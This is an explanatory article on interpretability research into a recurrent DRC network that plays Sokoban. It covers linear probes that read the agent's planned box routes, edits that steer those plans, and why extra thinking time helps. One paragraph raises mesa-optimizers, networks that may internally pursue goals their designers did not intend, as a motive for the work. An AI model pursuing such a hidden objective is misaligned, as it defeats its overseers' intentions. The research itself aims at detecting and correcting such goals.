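# How a recurrent Sokoban agent represents its plans, and whether its goals are separate from its search

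## What is Sokoban, and what agent learned to play it?

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle game on a grid of squares. Some squares are walls, the rest are floor, and a few floor squares are targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, pushes a box by walking into it, and wins by getting every box onto a target. In 2019 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a small neural network to play the game using only rewards as feedback, and it played so well that they suspected it was planning. Other researchers later looked inside networks of the same design, called the DRC, and found patterns of activity that predict where the boxes will go many moves ahead. They also found that editing these patterns changes how the network plays.

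### The game and its traps

The rules are short. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set them out in full: a box moves one square in the direction of the push, the player can never pull a box, and if a wall or a second box stands behind the first, nothing moves. The ban on pulling makes the game hard, because it makes many pushes permanent. Here is a tiny level, with # for a wall, @ for the player, $ for a box and a dot for a target:

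```
######
# $ .#
#   $#
#  @.#
######
```

The box against the right-hand wall is one push away from either target. If the player steps right and then up, the box moves onto the target in the top right corner, which makes the puzzle unsolvable even though it looks like progress. The other box touches the top wall, and the player would have to stand inside that wall to push it down, so it can only move left and right along the top row. The only target on that row now holds a box that can never move again, because walls block the two squares from which the player could push it out.

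The ten-move solution starts with the opposite push. The player goes up, up and right to reach the top right corner, pushes the box down onto the lower target, walks round to the left end of the top row, and pushes the remaining box right twice.

The reward makes the trap worse. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses a scheme that has become common for this game: −0.1 for every step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level. The fatal push earns its +1 on the second move, whereas the correct solution doesn't earn one until the fourth. Over the whole game, however, the ten-move solution earns 11 points. After the fatal push, the agent gets only step penalties, which bring its total to −11 by the 120-step limit that the same team used for testing. (Training discounts later rewards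 slightly, but that does not change the ranking here.) A simple rule such as "keep boxes out of corners" does not help either, because in this level the other box has to end up in that same corner.

So a good player must take later moves into account before making early ones. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves every large level quickly. His proof applies to boards of unlimited size, and the boards in this research are small, but much larger systems still struggle with the game. In *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 20% and 32% of four-box puzzles from pictures, depending on how many moves it had to commit to before seeing a new one. The set-up differs too much from the DRC's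 for a direct comparison.

### The Boxoban levels

The DRC agents in this line of work learned on Boxoban, a public collection of computer-generated levels that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released as *boxoban levels*. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 board, whose outer ring is always wall, leaving an 8×8 area to play in. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) introduced the generator in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They found that fewer than 0.7% of 40 million generated levels were repeats, so an agent that merely memorised solutions would do poorly on new levels.

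The collection has three sets, graded by difficulty. The unfiltered set is the generator's raw output, with 900,000 levels for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The medium set has 450,000 training levels and 50,000 validation levels, and the hard set has 3,332 levels in total.

The difficulty grades depend on what earlier networks failed to solve. Guez, Mirza and colleagues, who introduced the DRC in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), first trained a small version of the network whose memory they wiped after every move. It solved about 95% of the easy levels. They then generated new levels and kept, as medium, those that this network failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained a larger DRC on easy and medium levels until it solved about 85%, then kept medium-type levels that it also failed to solve in ten attempts. "Medium" therefore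 means roughly "too hard for a small network that starts from scratch at every move", so the set probably contains many levels where spreading computation over several moves helps. Some of its difficulty may only reflect the small size of the filtering network.

### How the network chooses a move

DRC stands for Deep Repeating ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a standard kind of recurrent network, which carries stored numbers from one moment to the next. Learned gates set how much old content it keeps and how much new content it writes. A ConvLSTM arranges its stored numbers on a grid and updates each square from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small table of weights, called a kernel, everywhere.

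In the Sokoban agents, the network's grid matches the board, so each square has its own stored numbers, called activations. The hidden state consists of these activations, which carry over from one round of computation to the next. A channel is one sheet of them, with one number per square. A tick is one pass through all the layers, and DRC(D,N) means D ConvLSTM layers run for N ticks per move. Most of the research concerns DRC(3,3), which has three layers of 32 channels each and runs three ticks per move.

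In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, a move comes about as follows.

1. An encoder turns the picture of the board into 32 channels. It consists of two convolutions (sliding kernels) with no nonlinear step in or after them, so together they amount to one weighted sum of nearby pixels. The encoder can pass on where the walls and boxes are. Anything that depends on a combination of facts, such as a box being stuck because walls touch it on two sides, has to wait for the layers above.
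2. The first ConvLSTM layer updates its hidden state from the encoded board, its own earlier state and the third layer's output from the previous tick.
3. The second layer does the same with the encoded board, its own earlier state and the first layer's fresh output. The third layer then takes its turn, with the second layer's output.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 twice more, on the same encoded board and with the same weights.
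5. A final network reads the third layer's hidden state and produces two things: a probability for each of the four moves, and an estimate of the reward still to come, called the value.

If s stands for the hidden state of all three layers, e for the encoded board and f for one tick, then the state after move t is

s(t) = f( f( f( s(t−1), e(t) ), e(t) ), e(t) ).

Every layer receives the encoded board at every tick, so the network never has to store where the walls or targets are. The formula also includes s(t−1), the hidden state from the previous move, so the network starts each move from what it computed during the last one. If the agent does hold a plan, it can store that plan in the hidden state.

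The loop from the third layer back to the first gives the network 3 × 3 = 9 sequential layers of computation per move. Each layer's kernels cover a three-by-three block of squares, so information can travel one square per layer, or nine squares per move, plus the encoder's own short reach. That is enough to cross the playable area in a straight line, but not to trace a long, winding route square by square within one move.

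A shortcut called pool-and-inject partly makes up for the slow spread of information. At each tick, the network takes each channel's average and maximum over the whole board, mixes them with learned weights, and adds the result to every square's input at the next tick. The input to a square at one end of the board can therefore reflect strong activity in a channel elsewhere, but not the location of that activity. Guez and colleagues trained networks without the extras to test what they contribute. The agent learned more slowly at first without pool-and-inject but reached the same level. Removing the loop from the last layer to the first made results vary more between training runs and end slightly lower.

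The network is tiny by current standards, with 1,285,125 parameters (adjustable weights). *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.8 million of them belong to the final network that turns the hidden state into a move. Any planning would have to happen in the encoder and the three recurrent layers, which together have fewer than half a million parameters.

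### What "model-free" means, and why planning came as a surprise

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward, and its methods are either model-based or model-free. A model-based agent has an explicit model of its environment, which predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action, and it chooses its moves by running that model forward. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learns such a model and uses it to search through possible futures. A model-free agent has no explicit model and computes an action or a value directly from what it observes.

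The DRC is model-free. Its training is of a type called actor-critic, in which the "actor" is the output that gives move probabilities and the "critic" is the value estimate. Suppose the agent makes move a, to which it gave probability π(a), when its value estimate was v, and the reward that follows adds up to g. Training then shifts the actor's weights in the direction

(g − v) ∇ log π(a).

If the outcome was better than the critic estimated, g − v is positive and training makes the move more likely in similar positions. If it was worse, training makes the move less likely. Training includes no example solutions and no objective for predicting the next board, and the network has no built-in search procedure.

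Earlier results suggested that model-free training would not be enough for Sokoban, and that an agent would need a separate component for looking ahead. Weber and colleagues found in 2017 that an ordinary model-free agent solved fewer than 60% of levels after a billion training steps, and a larger version reached 70%. An agent that used a learned model to imagine how the game might continue reached 85%.

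Guez and colleagues doubted that. "Model-free" describes how an agent is built and trained, but doesn't specify what its weights end up computing. Standard definitions tie planning to explicit look-ahead with a model, and the researchers asked whether a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly should count as planning under such a definition. They proposed judging by behaviour instead of settling the definition. An agent that plans should cope with new situations from a vast range of possibilities, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has more time to think.

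The DRC did well on all three counts. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfiltered test levels. A large ResNet, a deep network without memory, solved 96%, and the imagination-based agent of 2017, retrained in the same framework, solved 84%. Two designs with the structure of a planning algorithm built in did worst, at 57% and 56%. The DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its solve rate dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Weber and colleagues had reported a 34% loss in the same test. When Guez and colleagues cut the training set to 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on training levels, compared with 33.5 points for the smaller DRC(1,1). Extra thinking time before the first move raised the solve rate on medium levels by about 5%.

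The solve rates alone are weak evidence that the DRC plans, because a plain convolutional network with no memory or planning structure solved 92% of the unfiltered levels in the same comparison. The gain from thinking time is stronger evidence, because the network receives no new information during those steps and can only do more computation on what it already has. But Bush and colleagues pointed out that the behaviour might still be "merely a result of complex learned heuristics". They replaced the behavioural test with one that requires looking inside the agent. Under their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the evaluation influence what it does. This requires some ability to predict, but not an explicit model.

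### The two trained agents

Nearly everything known about how the DRC works internally comes from two trained networks. One belongs to FAR.AI, the AI safety research organisation where Taufeeque and colleagues work. Bush and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, trained the other. Both are DRC(3,3) networks trained on the 900,000 unfiltered Boxoban levels with IMPALA, an actor-critic method that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. The networks differ in ways that matter when comparing their results.

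| | FAR.AI's agent | Bush and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square | 8×8 grid, seven on/off indicators per square |
| Possible actions | four moves | four moves, or standing still |
| Cost per step | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Training steps | 2.003 billion | 250 million |
| Unfiltered test levels solved | 99.3% | 97.3% |

The symbolic input has a separate indicator for each kind of square: wall, empty floor, box, player, empty target, box on a target, and player on a target. FAR.AI's network instead receives colours, with green for the player, brown for boxes and red for targets. Its penalty per step is also ten times as large, and it has no action for standing still, so it can delay only by moving.

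The gap in solve rates mostly reflects the length of training. FAR.AI's agent solved 95.4% of the unfiltered test levels after 100 million steps and 97.9% after 500 million, so the Cambridge agent's 97.3% after 250 million is about what one would expect. Neither training recipe appears to produce a much stronger player.

By that stage, the unfiltered levels are too easy to reveal much. Between 500 million and 2 billion steps, FAR.AI's agent improved by 1.4 percentage points on them, but it rose from 66.6% to 76.6% on the medium validation levels. The medium levels also show a larger gap between the DRC and the ResNet that the same team trained for comparison. The ResNet has more than twice as many parameters and came within 1.4 points of the DRC on unfiltered levels, but it fell 17 points short on medium ones, at 59.4%. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) directly on medium levels, and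 it solved 91.5% of medium test levels after a billion steps, so the design can do better than 76.6%. FAR.AI's agent still fails almost a quarter of the medium validation levels, which gives researchers plenty of failures to study.

### The question about goals

Once trained, neither agent needs the reward in order to play. The board marks where the boxes should go, with targets shown as red pixels or as an indicator, and that information reaches every layer at every tick. The network may have learned a general way of routing boxes that takes the target squares as input, in which case someone could substitute other squares without changing the planning. Or training may have built the pursuit of targets into the planning weights, leaving no separate goal to replace. The difference matters beyond Sokoban because of mesa-optimizers, trained networks that pursue an objective through internal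 search, possibly a different objective from the one their designers intended. In *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues wrote that their longer-term aim was to detect such networks automatically, understand their goals, and modify either the goals or the planning. Modifying the goals alone is possible only if they are separate from the search, which researchers can check in a network this small.

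## Can the agent's future moves be read from its hidden state, and do they steer it?

A simple classifier that reads the DRC's activations can predict where the agent will push each box, often dozens of moves ahead. When researchers edit those activations, the agent often pushes the box a different way. The evidence for both findings is stronger for the boxes than for the agent's own steps.

### Linear probes

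Both teams used linear probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on the activations of a finished network. The network's own weights stay fixed. To answer a question about a square, such as which way a box will leave it, the probe multiplies each activation there by a learned weight and adds up the products. It has a separate set of weights for each possible answer, and it picks the answer with the highest total. If g is the list of activations and w_k is the list of weights for answer k, then the total, called a logit, is

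l_k = w_k · g.

If a square had only two activations, 3 and −1, weights of 1 and 2 for "left" would give "left" a logit of 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1. Weights of 1 and −1 for "right" would give "right" a logit of 3 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 4, so the probe would predict "right".

The probe has to be this simple for its success to be evidence about the network. A large classifier could work out a route by itself from the positions of the walls and boxes. A probe that computes only one weighted sum per answer cannot search for a route, so if it predicts a push twenty moves away, the network has probably already done most of the planning.

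### What the probes looked for

Before training a probe, Bush and colleagues had to guess what the network might store. They guessed that it plans in terms of single squares, because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbours and the hidden state has the same layout as the board. They defined two concepts, each of which labels every square up, down, left, right or never.

For each square, Agent Approach Direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and Box Push Direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label is "never" if the event does not happen in the rest of the game.

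Take again the small level with two boxes:

```
######
# $ .#
#   $#
#  @.#
######
```

In the ten-move solution, the agent pushes the box by the right-hand wall down once and the other box right twice. So at the start, Box Push Direction is "down" for the first box's square, "right" for the second box's square and the square to its right, and "never" for the other nine open squares. After the agent pushes the first box down, the label on that box's old square changes to "never".

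Agent Approach Direction changes more often. The agent enters the square above its starting point from below on its first move and from the right on its fifth. At the start, the square's label records only the arrival from below. After the first move, it records the arrival from the right.

These labels describe what this agent goes on to do, including its mistakes, so they can be assigned only after the game ends. Bush and colleagues therefore ran their trained agent through 3,000 episodes on training levels and 1,000 on validation levels, yielding about 107,000 moves for training the probes and 26,000 for testing. After the last tick of each move, they recorded the cell state, the part of an LSTM's hidden state that holds longer-term information.

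They trained probes of two sizes for each of the three layers. A 1×1 probe uses only the 32 activations at the square being predicted, so with five labels it has 160 weights. A 3×3 probe also uses the activations at the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. As a baseline, they trained probes of both sizes on the board alone.

### F1, and how well the probes did

Accuracy would be a poor measure here. Most squares never see a box, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right about box pushes on roughly nine squares in ten without predicting a single one. Both teams reported F1 instead, which combines two rates. For the label "up", precision is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true "up" squares that the probe finds. Then

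F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose ten squares have the label "up", and the probe predicts "up" for eight squares, six of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, its recall is 6/10, or 60%, and its F1 is about 67%. A probe that never predicts "up" scores zero on that label because it finds none of the ten squares, no matter how many other squares have the label "never".

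Bush and colleagues used macro F1, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for the five labels, so the four directions make up four-fifths of the result. Averaging their published scores for each label gives these values, in per cent:

| Probe reads | Box push, 1×1 | Box push, 3×3 | Agent approach, 1×1 | Agent approach, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 80.2 | 88.5 |
| Layer 2 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 85.6 | 88.9 |
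| Layer 3 | 87.4 | 93.9 | 85.2 | 89.6 |
| Board only | 25.4 | 52.3 | 22.6 | 46.2 |

The 1×1 probe given only the board can barely predict which way a box will be pushed, because a box looks the same whichever way it will go. It scores zero for "up", "down" and "left", and its "right" predictions are correct 27% of the time, about as often as a random guess among four directions. A 1×1 probe given the network's activations predicts box pushes with a macro F1 of up to 93.5%.

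Widening the probes from one square to nine roughly doubles the baseline's scores, since the neighbouring squares show where walls and boxes block the way. The probes on the activations gain much less, and at layer 2 the box score rises by only 1.2 points. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network stores information about a square at that square's own position in the hidden state, and their results with larger probes, up to 7×7, supported this. The conclusion holds best for layer 2. At layers 1 and 3, the neighbours add nearly seven points to the box score, removing about half of the remaining shortfall, so those layers seem to store some information one square away.

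The baseline uses only a three-by-three patch of the board, but information from the whole board can reach every square of the hidden state within a few ticks. The comparison therefore shows that the probes' predictions don't come from the immediate surroundings. It doesn't rule out that the activations summarise a wider area of the board in a form that happens to predict the direction.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes often contained mistakes, but box routes had far fewer than agent routes. Most errors in the agent routes were in stretches where the agent walks without pushing a box. The network almost always corrected the mistakes on later moves, so the researchers interpreted the flawed routes as intermediate stages of a plan. They suspected that the network plans the boxes'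 routes first and fills in the agent's movements around them.

### Questions that worked less well

The same team tried several other concepts. One version dropped the directions and covered only whether the agent would step onto a square again, or push a box off it. This is easier to predict, yet the scores rose only mildly, so the network does appear to store directions. Another version covered which way the agent would leave a square and from which direction a box would arrive. The 1×1 probes did somewhat worse on these, especially for the agent. That fits the game's mechanics, because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto it.

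An agent could store its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". To test this, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action up to ten moves ahead. Each probe took a layer's entire cell state as input and had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the 1×1 probes, yet these probes beat the board-only baseline by only a small margin. The network's plan is apparently more like a map with arrows on it than a list. Such a map does not fully determine the order of events, since it may show four box routes without showing which one comes first.

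Choosing the right concept to probe for was also hard for AI research systems. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave several of these systems a trained Sokoban agent and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked, but withheld the findings and web access. The best system, a group of six AI agents that pick their own research directions, recovered 8.33 of the 11 main findings on average. The others recovered between 6% and 19%, and judging by their records, they seem to have settled early on unsuitable concepts. The original study may well have been in the models' training data, though simple recall would probably have produced higher scores than the weaker systems got. Even the best system was better at finding concepts in the network than at using them to change the agent's behaviour.

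### The same test on harder levels

FAR.AI's agent, which trained for eight times as long, gave similar results. Taufeeque and colleagues used the same square-by-square design as Bush and colleagues, but with more activations as input to each probe. They used the LSTM's output as well as its cell state, which makes 64 activations per square in each layer, and usually combined all three layers. They trained the probes on games from the hard set and tested them on 1,000 medium levels. The training data left out the first five moves of each game because the plan is still forming then.

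The probe for box directions reached an F1 of 86.4%, and the one for agent directions reached 72.3%. The box probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The median solution to an unfiltered training level is shorter than that, at 30 steps.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, who averaged over labels. Taufeeque and colleagues pooled the labels into a single count and used harder levels. Their agent probe also predicts how the agent will leave a square, the version Bush and colleagues found harder to read, which may account for part of the 14-point gap between boxes and agent. Still, a linear probe could read box routes far in advance in both networks, despite their different inputs, rewards and training lengths, so the finding is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run.

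### Why a good prediction does not show use

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about what the agent will do, but not whether the network uses that information to choose moves. The game has no randomness, and the trained Cambridge agent always picks the move it rates highest, so the board and the hidden state together determine everything the agent will do. The activations must therefore contain some information about future moves, and a probe may detect it in activity that has no influence on those moves.

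Besides choosing moves, the DRC has to estimate future reward, which depends partly on how many steps the agent will need. It could use a record of its future route only for that estimate and choose its moves by much simpler rules.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for a network that predicts legal moves in a board game. Probes are mainly evidence that the network represents the board, and interventions are mainly evidence that its predictions depend on that representation. An intervention changes the internal state without changing the input. If the output then changes as expected from the new content, the network must be using that content in some way.

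Plans can be tested more strictly. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a paper on language models that write stories, cites work by Hanna and Ameisen in which a strong causal account of planning requires an edit to affect both the future event and the steps that prepare for it. In Sokoban, an edit that marks a distant square should change how the agent gets there, including moves the researcher didn't specify.

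### Steering the agent onto the longer route

Bush and colleagues turned their probes into tools for editing. To make the network represent a square as having label k, they added the probe's weights for that label to the square's activations:

g' = g + w_k.

The new logit is w_k · g + w_k · w_k. The added term is the squared length of w_k, which is positive, so the edit always pushes the probe's reading towards the chosen label. It may or may not change the agent's behaviour.

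The test used levels in which the agent can take a short route or a long one, and normally takes the short one. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets lie in one region, which the agent can reach by either of two paths. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. The researchers drew 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected them to make eight versions of each, for a total of 200 levels per type.

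In each intervention, the researchers added the "never" weights at the squares of the short route at every step of the game. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at one square, either the first square of the long route or the square where the fourth box stood, until the agent stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route.

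For comparison, they repeated everything with the weights of untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar length. These are the success rates in per cent, averaged over five probes:

| Edited layer | Agent-Shortcut, trained | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

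Trained probes succeeded more often than random ones in every case, but random probes worked surprisingly often in some cases, and their success varied widely. For Agent-Shortcut levels at layer 3, random probes succeeded 27.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. Success rates cannot fall below zero, so at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded in well over half of the levels. This is probably because these levels offer only two routes, so any disturbance that puts the agent off the short one may send it down the other. The clearest result is therefore for boxes at layer 3, where trained probes succeeded 80.6% of the time and random ones almost never did.

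Bush and colleagues read out the plan again four steps into the edited games. In their examples, the arrows had moved to the long route, along unedited squares. The edit had therefore changed the plan beyond the marked squares, which comes close to meeting the stricter standard.

Further tests multiplied w_k by different constants to vary the strength of the edit, and edited between zero and three squares on the long route. Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones also failed, probably because they push the activations far outside their range in training. Editing more squares on the long route helped when the edit was weak but hurt when it was strong.

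When the team left out the "never" marks and kept only the arrows, success fell in both types of level, but much more sharply in the Agent-Shortcut levels. Arrows along a new route seem to influence where boxes go, whereas the agent's own path seems to depend more on which squares the network has marked to avoid. The 98.8% success rate was therefore due in large part to marking the short path "never".

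### Edits that rescue a lost game

Making an agent play worse is a limited achievement, since almost any damage to a network can do that. Bush and colleagues therefore built 200 further levels, called Cutoff levels, in which the agent's normal play always fails. Here is a small level on the same principle:

```
########
#  #####
#  #####
#@$. $.#
#  #####
########
```

If the player moves right, it pushes the first box onto the nearer target and earns a point, but the box then blocks the corridor and the player can never reach the second box. The solution is to go around the first box and push it up, walk through the corridor to push the second box onto its target, and then come back for the first.

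The researchers tried two small edits, separately and together. The "Box-Only" edit marked the first box's square with the direction that would move the box out of the way ("up" in this example). The "Agent-Only" edit marked the target at the mouth of the corridor as a square the agent would step onto. They repeated the edits at every tick until the agent had moved the first box, then stopped.

Both kinds of edit let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, and they helped about as much as extra thinking time. The Agent-Only result is more informative because that edit contains no instruction about the box, yet the agent still pushed the box aside. This is what we would expect if the network checks its box pushes against the agent's planned path.

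At layer 2, the Agent-Only edit was highly successful, while the Box-Only edit did no better than random weights. At layer 3, the Box-Only edit did much better than the Agent-Only edit. Bush and colleagues suggested that the network detects conflicts between its plans at layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3, and still revises box routes at layer 3. If so, an edit that first inserts the agent's path at layer 3 comes too late for the network to detect a conflict. This explanation fits the results, but the team did not trace the proposed computation.

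The rescue only requires the agent to avoid one bad push at the start. An edit that merely disturbed that first choice could also save some games, so random weights are again the right comparison.

### The smallest edit that changes the reading

Taufeeque and colleagues tested a shorter-term effect on FAR.AI's agent by checking whether an edit changes the direction of a move. They first added a fixed multiple of the probe's weights, much as Bush and colleagues had done, but the agent began to move at random, so they switched to an edit no larger than necessary.

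Let h be the activations, p the probe's weights for the desired direction, and α a target value for the logit. Among all the edited states h' whose logit is at least α, they chose the one closest to h. Moving h in any direction at right angles to p leaves the logit unchanged, so the shortest way to raise it is to move along p itself. The solution is

h' = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²,

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The max ensures that nothing changes if the logit is already high enough.

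In the earlier two-number example, the activations are 3 and −1 and the weights for "left" are 1 and 2, so the logit for "left" is 1 and ‖p‖² is 1 + 4 = 5. Suppose α is 11. The logit is 10 below α, and 10/5 = 2, so the edit adds two copies of p and the activations become 5 and 3. The new logit is 5 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 11. The logit for "right", with weights 1 and −1, drops from 4 to 2, so the probe now predicts "left".

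If the activations had been 5 and 2, the logit for "left" would have started at 9, and the edit would have added only 0.4 copies of p. A fixed edit would add the same amount in both cases, so it would add too little in one or too much in the other.

The team applied such edits at every step and checked whether the agent followed the new direction. For each move, they tried the three directions the agent would not have taken. The average effect is the share of attempts that worked. The best-case effect counts a move as a success if at least one of the three alternatives worked.

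| Probe used for the edit | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 7.1% | 20.7% |

These figures are from the revised paper. Another version gives slightly lower ones for the boxes, 43.7% and 77.8%. In both versions, the agent follows an edit to a box's direction almost half the time, even though it had chosen a different direction. Edits based on probes for the next box or the next target had much weaker effects.

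The researchers reported a best-case figure because many of the attempted pushes would ruin the level, and they wanted to know whether the agent would accept at least one alternative. But if each of the three attempts worked independently 49.3% of the time, at least one would work for 87% of moves. For the agent directions, the same calculation turns 7.1% into 19.8%, almost exactly what the researchers measured. The best-case figures are therefore about what one would expect from three tries, and the averages better show how strong the edits are.

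### Why the agent's own steps are harder to steer

Bush and colleagues redirected the agent's walk in up to 98.8% of levels by editing its hidden state, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed the steps of FAR.AI's agent only 7.1% of the time. Moves chosen at random would match a given direction about a quarter of the time, so Taufeeque's edits mostly failed to steer the agent.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each team tested. The Cambridge interventions also closed the short path with "never" marks, which mattered most for this kind of steering. They used levels where the agent could choose freely between two paths and had no box to push on the way. The FAR.AI test covered all kinds of moves, including pushes. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues explained that the network's record of the agent's movement affects its moves only when the agent is not pushing a box,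 and that they had not filtered pushes out of their data.

Tests on small hand-made levels support that explanation. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues placed a single box next to a target and gave the agent two equally good paths to the box. Without any edits, the agent took three steps to the right, then turned round and went left. When they edited the agent directions on the first step only, it committed to whichever path they had marked. In a similar level where the box had two equally good routes, editing the agent directions did not steer the agent, but editing the box directions did. The agent's own path appears to matter mainly where the plan for the boxes leaves a choice open.

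The probes are also imperfect. Training rewards a probe for using any activation that helps it predict, including ones that accompany the plan without affecting the moves. Part of an edit along the probe's weights therefore changes activations that have no effect on the moves. The 2025 paper puts this strongly, under the heading "Probes find a predictive, not causal representation", and reports that edits to single channels, made without any probe, steer the agent's steps in 53.2% of cases by the best-case measure. For the boxes, single-channel edits do only slightly better than probe edits, at 86.3% against 82.5%. "Not causal" is therefore too strong for the box probe, which finds a close approximation of something the network does use.

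### When the agent does not follow

Taufeeque and colleagues found that even for boxes, the edits worked only when the new push would not ruin the level in an obvious way. For example, the agent did not push a box against a wall if the box could no longer reach a target from there. The edited direction evidently competes with other information in the network, which still receives the true board at every tick. The agent might avoid these pushes because it evaluates the whole plan, or because it has learned a simpler rule against pushing boxes into hopeless positions. The intervention results alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

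The effects of edits also tend to fade once the editing stops. In a nearly empty level, the researchers used the box probe to impose a roundabout route for four steps. The agent followed it for those steps, but on the fifth, without the edit, the network formed a simpler route with fewer turns and the agent took that instead. The same happened in most cases where the researchers imposed an inferior plan and then stopped editing. In the level with two equally good paths, however, a single edit on the first step determined which one the agent took.

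## Why does the agent solve more puzzles when it is given time to think?

The agent often starts to play before it has finished planning. When researchers make it process the opening board for longer, its planned routes become longer and more accurate, and it makes fewer early pushes that it cannot undo. The agent also gives itself extra computation by walking in circles before it pushes a box.

### How much the extra time helps

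During a thinking step, the network processes the same board again and the game ignores the move it picks. Guez and colleagues forced up to ten of these steps at the start of each game, testing five trained networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, and found the gain of about 5% mentioned earlier. An ordinary LSTM, which has a memory but does not arrange it on a grid, showed no gain in the same test. Memory and extra time are therefore not enough, and the network must also have learned a computation that benefits from more steps.

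In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave of FAR.AI repeated the experiment with their own agent on all 50,000 medium validation levels. Their agent has no action for standing still, so they fed it the first picture several times and let only its hidden state change. With six thinking steps, the network completes 21 ticks before its first real move instead of three.

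The solve rate rose from 76.6% with no thinking steps to 81.3% with six, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. It levelled off or fell slightly with more steps, up to the maximum of 16 tested. For comparison, the agent's second billion training steps raised its solve rate on the same levels by 6.2 points.

FAR.AI measured a gain of 4.7 percentage points with six steps. The 2025 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues attributes this gain to ten repetitions of the first observation, in a passage about the results of Guez and colleagues. Ten is the largest number that Guez and colleagues tried, so the 2025 paper probably merged the two experiments.

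Behind the net gain, some levels got better and others got worse:

| Result with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of medium levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
| No longer solved | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, higher total reward | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, same reward | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, lower reward | 5.26% |
| Failed both times, same or higher reward | 15.14% |
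| Failed both times, lower reward | 1.36% |

When given time to think, the agent solved 29% of the levels it would otherwise have failed, and failed 3% of those it would otherwise have solved. In levels it solved both with and without that time, a higher reward can only mean fewer steps. Among these levels, thinking shortened the solution more than three times as often as it lengthened it.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also sorted the levels by the fewest thinking steps the agent needed to solve them. Levels that needed more steps tended to require more moves even in their shortest solutions, which the researchers had computed with a conventional search program. We would expect this pattern if the network builds its routes piece by piece and long routes take more time.

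### The plan grows from tick to tick

More computation on the same board could help the agent even without planning, because extra ticks work somewhat like extra layers, and a deeper network might be better at recognising good and bad positions. Both teams therefore read out the agent's plan during the thinking steps to see whether it changed.

Bush and colleagues kept their agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 games and applied their 1×1 probes after each of the 15 ticks. In all three layers, the macro F1 rose over the ticks for both box directions and agent directions. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also measured the length of the plan by following the probe's arrows from square to square, starting at each box, and adding up the lengths of these chains. In their agent, both the plan length and the F1 increased.

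Length alone would be a poor measure, because a chain of arrows can also grow in a wrong direction. The rising F1 means that the added arrows mostly match pushes the agent later makes. Those pushes could still be bad ones, because the probe's labels come from the agent's later behaviour, and the F1 would also rise if the network settled more firmly on a bad plan. The higher solve rate is the evidence that the plans improve.

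Taufeeque and colleagues explained in 2025 why the plan needs time. The network's weights extend a planned path by only a few squares per tick, so a short route generally connects a box to a target before a long one does. The small level from the beginning illustrates the danger:

```
######
# $ .#
#   $#
#  @.#
######
```

The box by the right-hand wall has a one-square route to either target. Pushing it up is a mistake only because the other box needs the corner target, and the plan doesn't show this conflict until it includes the other box's route along the top row. Here that route is two squares long, and the network could complete it quickly. In a real level, the route that reveals the conflict may run around several walls, and an agent that moves after three ticks may not have finished planning it.

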